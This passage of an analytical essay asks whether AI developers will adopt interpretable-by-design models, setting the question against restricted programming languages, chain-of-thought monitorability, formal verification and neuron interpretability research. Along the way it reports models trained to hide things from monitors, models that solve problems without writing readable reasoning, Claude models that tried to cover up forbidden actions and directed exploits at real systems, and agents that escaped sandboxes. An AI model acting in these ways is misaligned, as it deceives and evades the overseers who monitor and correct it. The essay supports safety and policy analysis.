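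A developer could therefore refuse recurrent designs and still gradually lose readable reasoning. A ban on recursion doesn't weaken this way as a program grows.

Some evidence suggests that developers can recover part of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The reward uses no monitor, so training does not give the model practice at deceiving one. The method improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In one of them, this was because earlier training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. If the method works on frontier models without much loss of capability, the alignment tax for readable reasoning could be small. It would probably help less with a model that can solve the problem before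 it writes anything.

### Reporting what the architecture allows

Outsiders can't tell how much readability a developer has given up unless the developer discloses it. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a measure that companies could publish without revealing their designs. Google DeepMind proposed this measure, called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of consecutive calculations a model can do without writing anything readable. A company might report that its deepest widely used model has 1.8 times the depth of a named public model. An outside evaluator could confirm this by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report that a figure was false.

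The proposal also covers unreleased models that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Otherwise a company could invest heavily in an unreadable design before anyone outside knew about it. Companies would also publish how they intend to trade performance against monitorability, and let outside experts test their evidence. MISRA has similar requirements for compliance claims.

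Some of the pressure to disclose now comes from law and policy. Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file the evaluations that the 2025 statement requested with the EU's AI Office. The regulator then learns about a loss of monitorability, but the filing does not prevent it. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) goes further and argues that developers must not sacrifice scrutiny to gain capability. OpenAI's proposal for shared rules would make monitorability the first safety check, but it does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

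As of early December 2026, readable reasoning is weakened but still in use. OpenAI uses it and hopes to add monitors that read a network's internal activity directly, which is a form of after-the-fact interpretation. According to draganover, Anthropic is also discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

### Who would pay for an interpretable model

An understandable model that costs more could still compete if customers paid extra for it. Guide Labs is the clearest test, because interpretability is its main selling point. On 3 June 2026 it launched Clarity, a chat service that runs on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel that lists the concepts behind each piece of an answer, and a button that strengthens or suppresses a chosen concept.

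The launch post's examples suggest why this may be hard to sell. In one, a user asks about African animals, gets an answer about wildlife on land, and strengthens the concept "Marine Sea Life" to get fish. Plant and Guo concede that a customer can often get the same result by rewording the prompt, which works with any chatbot. They think suppressing concepts is more distinctive. In their example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, but the description becomes neutral when they suppress "Person-Role Nouns". They conclude that one can be more confident using the chatbot to support hiring.

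That should not convince an employer, because one neutral description is little evidence of how the model would rank applicants. The concept's name doesn't mention gender either, yet suppressing the concept removed the gender from the answer. This may be a case of concept leakage.

Adebayo makes a stronger commercial argument, that customers could correct a model's behaviour without retraining it. He reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs cut Steerling-8B's rate of them from 80% to 29%, a bigger improvement than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. That could save a customer a significant amount of money, but a model that still produces harmful output 29% of the time on such a test also needs other safeguards.

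Clarity is an invitation-only research preview. Its launch post invites companies to become partners but lists no price and no paying customer. Guide Labs has raised $9.3 million in a first round of funding led by Initialized Capital. This shows that investors expect demand, but not that customers have spent anything. In *Interpretable foundation models*, Guide Labs claims that experts in medicine, lending and drug discovery want to know why a model gave its answer. That is plausible, especially in drug discovery, where a chemist may learn more from the reason a molecule should work than from the prediction alone, but it is still a seller's account of what buyers need.

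Banks seem to want to see inside language models. In a podcast introduced by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, two Barclays analysts discuss their own method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. This suggests at least one large bank is developing tools to inspect models rather than waiting to buy one that is interpretable by design. Some lenders made a similar choice with complex credit models.

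No bank, hospital or drug company appears to have said publicly that it pays for a language model that is interpretable by design. Some may pay for one under confidential contracts, and Clarity has been available for only six months. Buyers would also face a version of the lemons problem, because it is hard to tell from a list of plausible concept names whether the names are accurate.

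## Whether the software record carries over to AI

Carmakers accepted restrictions on C, NVIDIA chose SPARK for some of its most sensitive firmware, and many other firms kept unrestricted C. These cases suggest an argument about who will accept AI models that are interpretable by design. Its six premises are that restrictions on how people build a system tend to spread when:

1. they buy a property that somebody can check;
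2. they cost little, or later repay the firm that bears the cost;
3. buyers or regulators can see the benefit;
4. the people who suffer from a failure can make the builder pay;
5. firms can adopt them piece by piece, with escape hatches;
6. checking unrestricted systems afterwards works worse.

These are only tendencies. Carmakers adopted MISRA C even though no tool can check many of its rules with certainty, so a restriction can spread without meeting every condition. An interpretable design that met very few of the conditions would need a mandate, and even that might not be enough, since many projects ignored the Ada mandate.

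### A property to check

The software restrictions with the clearest benefits each guarantee a specific property. Safe Rust prevents memory corruption, and a ban on recursion lets an engineer calculate how much stack a program needs. Interpretable designs are meant to make a model understandable, but there is no agreed definition or measure of understandability. Gao and colleagues warn that an explanation built into a model can sound plausible and still misrepresent the model's reasoning.

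Restricting a network is also harder than restricting a program, because nobody writes a network's weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A programmer who is not allowed to use recursion knows what the function is for, can rewrite it as a loop, and can explain any exception in a deviation record. Training only searches for weights that predict well within the restriction, so it may find weights that obey the rule but defeat its purpose, as happened with the SoLU design. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls developers' ignorance of how their own AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The interpretability company Goodfire wants to steer what models learn during training, but says people often mistake this for a plan to write networks by hand.

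One reply is that nobody needs to understand the whole model. "Understandable" has no specification, but a narrower property such as "never opens a file outside this folder" can be specified and perhaps proved.

### Proof instead of readability

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, took this idea very far. They want the powerful AI systems that people deploy to be mostly ordinary software instead of neural networks:

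1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. People, with AI's help, specify what the finished system must and must not do.
3. AI writes ordinary code for the task, either from its own knowledge or by taking the trained network apart.
4. AI also writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and the hardware refuses to run code without one.

They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof took people years. They expect AI to make such proofs routine. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One checker they mention is only 300 lines of Python.

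Some theorists object that a sufficiently general AI could run any program, and that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers that engineers routinely write programs whose behaviour they can predict. Restricted language subsets also depend on engineers being able to do this.

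The possible loss of capability is a more serious problem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss. They argue that networks succeed because training can improve them in small steps, which no longer matters once the learning is over. But a model may be able to do things that it can't write down as code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering method they had discovered, but not the method they use to recognise their mother. It therefore describes this kind of translation as a form of capability reduction. Much of what customers want from a language model, such as judging the tone of an email, is probably hard to program for the same reason that recognising a face is.

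*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods, some of which keep the neural network. The developer supplies a specification of acceptable effects and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. An auditor might find the world model much easier to read than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Dalrymple and colleagues think that dangerous AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

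Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at JPL used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool covered bugs in the code, but not the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

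The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Dickson thinks such a proof would require simulating an entire human body, some 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that some proposals are narrower, such as a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That seems feasible, because a list of forbidden sequences is a specification, but the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

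Advocates and critics disagree much less about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified programs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that limits on sending data out always hold. These proofs concern the software around the model, so nobody has to understand the model. They establish a more definite property than any current interpretable design offers, and a customer who can get them may need such a design less.

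### One-off and recurring costs

Firms accepted software restrictions that added little overhead, such as Google's bounds checks, or that saved money, such as SPARK, which made Lockheed's testing cheaper. Weight-sparse transformers do not meet this condition, because they need at least 100 times as much compute as comparable ordinary models. Steerling-8B might meet it, but nobody has directly measured how much extra compute it needs.

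A high initial cost need not rule out proof if developers pay it only once. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers have to repeat thorough safety evaluations for every new model, whereas a good specification and method of proof could serve many models. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluations cost $60 million per model, while proof costs $500 million to develop and then $10 million per model. Proof would be cheaper in total from the eleventh model onward. *AI Security Priorities* expects coding agents to make verification practical for software that used to need too much expert labour, so the initial cost may well fall.

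Extra compute can't be spread out in this way, because the developer needs it again for every new model and every answer, so only a better method would reduce it.

Developers now spend a lot of time investigating their own models, and an understandable design might make up for part of its penalty by making this work faster. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into finding out why. A design that shortened such an investigation from weeks to days could be worth a modest penalty. Neither Guide Labs nor OpenAI's sparse-model team appears to have measured this kind of time saving.

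### Who sees the benefit and who pays for failures

Buyers of interpretable AI are currently more like the router buyers in the lemons example than NVIDIA's customers, whose reviewers could understand a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues think formal guarantees would help outsiders judge AI. In other dangerous industries, a developer has to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, and regulators can dispute them. Parties that distrust each other could also check the same proof, much as nuclear treaties have depended on each side's ability to verify what the other is doing. But a readable network doesn't come with a proof, so its buyers would need another kind of evidence.

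Researchers could test whether an interpretable design with named concepts helps auditors find faults. They would train hidden faults into several models, and independent auditors would look for them with and without the design. Similar tests already exist for ordinary models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that studying individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. If auditors found twice as many faults in models with named concepts, a bank could see the benefit without knowing how the concepts worked.

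Even a buyer who sees the benefit may not pay for it if the failures harm someone else. Liability can correct this, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will extend it to AI systems. A developer who can show how a model reached its answer may be able to defend the product more easily in court. But the developer could also rely on test results and logs, much as lenders can rely on after-the-fact explanations.

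Tegmark and Omohundro want a stronger rule, modelled on American drug approval. Developers would have to prove that a potentially harmful AI met agreed standards before anyone could use it, which would put the responsibility on the seller. Powerful hardware would enforce the rule by running only certified code. That would avoid the lax enforcement that undermined the Ada mandate, if every maker of such hardware took part. But the comparison with drugs partly weakens their case, because regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, and doctors prescribe some that work in ways nobody fully understands. An AI regulator who followed this example might demand more testing and never require a proof or an interpretable model.

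Liability also does little to prevent the worst outcomes. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives a developer little extra reason to prevent a disaster whose costs would far exceed the company's assets.

### Replacing one piece at a time

Linux's developers and NVIDIA could adopt stricter languages gradually because the parts of a program connect through defined interfaces. If a Rust function takes the same inputs as the C function it replaces and returns the same results, the rest of the program can stay as it is. The layers of a neural network have no comparable specification. Training adjusts them all together, so each layer comes to depend on unspecified details of the others. An engineer who replaced one layer with a readable version would usually have to retrain the layers around it.

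Formal verification has the same problem. Engineers normally prove a large system safe by proving properties of its parts, which requires a specification for each part. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of an AI system have no specification, and they cite research on tools that divide a system into components and infer what each must guarantee to the others.

Some interpretable designs do allow a more gradual move. Gao and colleagues describe B-cos language models, which are made by changing some of the basic operations of an ordinary pretrained model and fine-tuning it so that its explanations more faithfully reflect the evidence it used. This is a little like Google recompiling its C++ code with bounds checks. Other designs have side channels that serve as escape hatches, such as Steerling-8B's residual. One such design, CB-LLM, uses adversarial training to remove information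 about the named concepts from the side channel. This training only encourages the separation, whereas Rust's compiler enforces the boundary of an unsafe block.

Gradual adoption is much easier outside the neural network. An AI product includes a lot of ordinary software, which might control what files the model can open or which actions need a person's approval. Dalrymple and colleagues think modest tools such as verified sensors and remote kill switches may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. For a self-driving car, they suggest software that monitors whether the assumptions of the world model still hold and, if they fail, hands over to a backup system with fewer guarantees, because switching off the driving system on a motorway would be dangerous.

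### Reading ordinary networks

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an influential paper that likened interpretability research to reverse-engineering, in which a programmer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is optimistic in one respect, because compiled programs usually come from source code that a person wrote, while neural networks don't. Still, if researchers can read ordinary networks well enough, few developers will choose ones designed to be understandable, just as better tools for checking C have already reduced the pressure on firms to switch to another language.

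For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons were nearly impossible to interpret. The leading explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped produce some of it.

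Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job by his estimate, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks many neurons seemed uninterpretable because their jobs grow by association. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

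Cammarata's work on an older image-recognition network may matter more for demand. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable after ordinary changes that help deep layers learn, without a larger network or different training data. If this holds more widely, developers may get readable neurons as a by-product of better engineering, without sacrificing anything for interpretability.

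Other groups have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so researchers can trace circuits without training a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of a Gospel, and added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

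In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more systematic tests on a different Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised modules, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. That test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, a model that is wrong 5% of the time will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case.

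Even if a person can understand each neuron, a model may also use too many of them to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions of all the neurons the largest model needs for one token. Software can pick out the most important ones, but the reader then has to trust that the rest don't matter.

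The 92.2% figure comes from one model and excludes a module that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted that module, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. Neurons are also only part of a transformer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the running state that passes between layers. testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to the leading companies' private models.

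Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods for steering models.

Even so, these findings probably weaken the case for interpretable designs more than better bug-finding tools weaken the case for Rust. Rust's guarantee covers every possible input, which a fuzzer can't match however good it becomes. No current interpretable language model guarantees that people will understand it, so tools for ordinary models have a much lower standard to meet.

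The big developers also seem to want answers to particular questions more than complete understanding. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help solve. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore needs more urgently to look inside its models, but it plans to do so by monitoring the internal activity of ordinary ones.

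### What to expect in different markets

Frontier developers are the least likely to adopt interpretable designs for their main products. A developer might accept a delay of a few months if the design made dangerous faults much easier to find. Probably none would accept a 100-fold penalty unless a rule required it of all of them. If the neuron findings hold up in the largest private models, even a small penalty will be hard to justify. But demand could rise quickly if monitoring missed a serious fault that an interpretable design would have exposed.

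A bank or hospital can accept a weaker model for a narrow job, because a system that sorts medical records doesn't have to be good at programming. These buyers could support a modest market for interpretable language models if independent tests showed that auditors catch more of the faults in these models than in ordinary ones. Without such tests, most will probably buy an ordinary model and add tools to explain it.

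Credit lenders will probably keep using both simple and complex models as long as the law accepts after-the-fact explanations. Rudin's proposed ban on some black-box models could change most of that market, because lenders would lose little accuracy by switching to simple ones.

Makers of cars and industrial machines already work with safety assessors, and their products do limited tasks. Before restricting a neural network itself, they will probably surround it with conventional software that they can verify. If assessors treated readable circuits as evidence of safety, much as IEC 61508 encourages using language subsets with C, suppliers would have a reason to train restricted networks too. For a small network, even a 100-fold increase in training cost can be affordable. Training that normally costs $1,000 would cost $100,000, which is less than many engineers earn in a year. Running the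 larger calculation in every car might be harder.

Formally verified software around AI models should spread fastest because its guarantees are definite, AI is making the proofs easier to produce, and engineers can replace one component at a time. Developers also suffer directly when an agent escapes its sandbox, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If proofs become easy to produce and developers still run powerful agents in unverified sandboxes a few years from now, the software record will have been a poor guide to AI.
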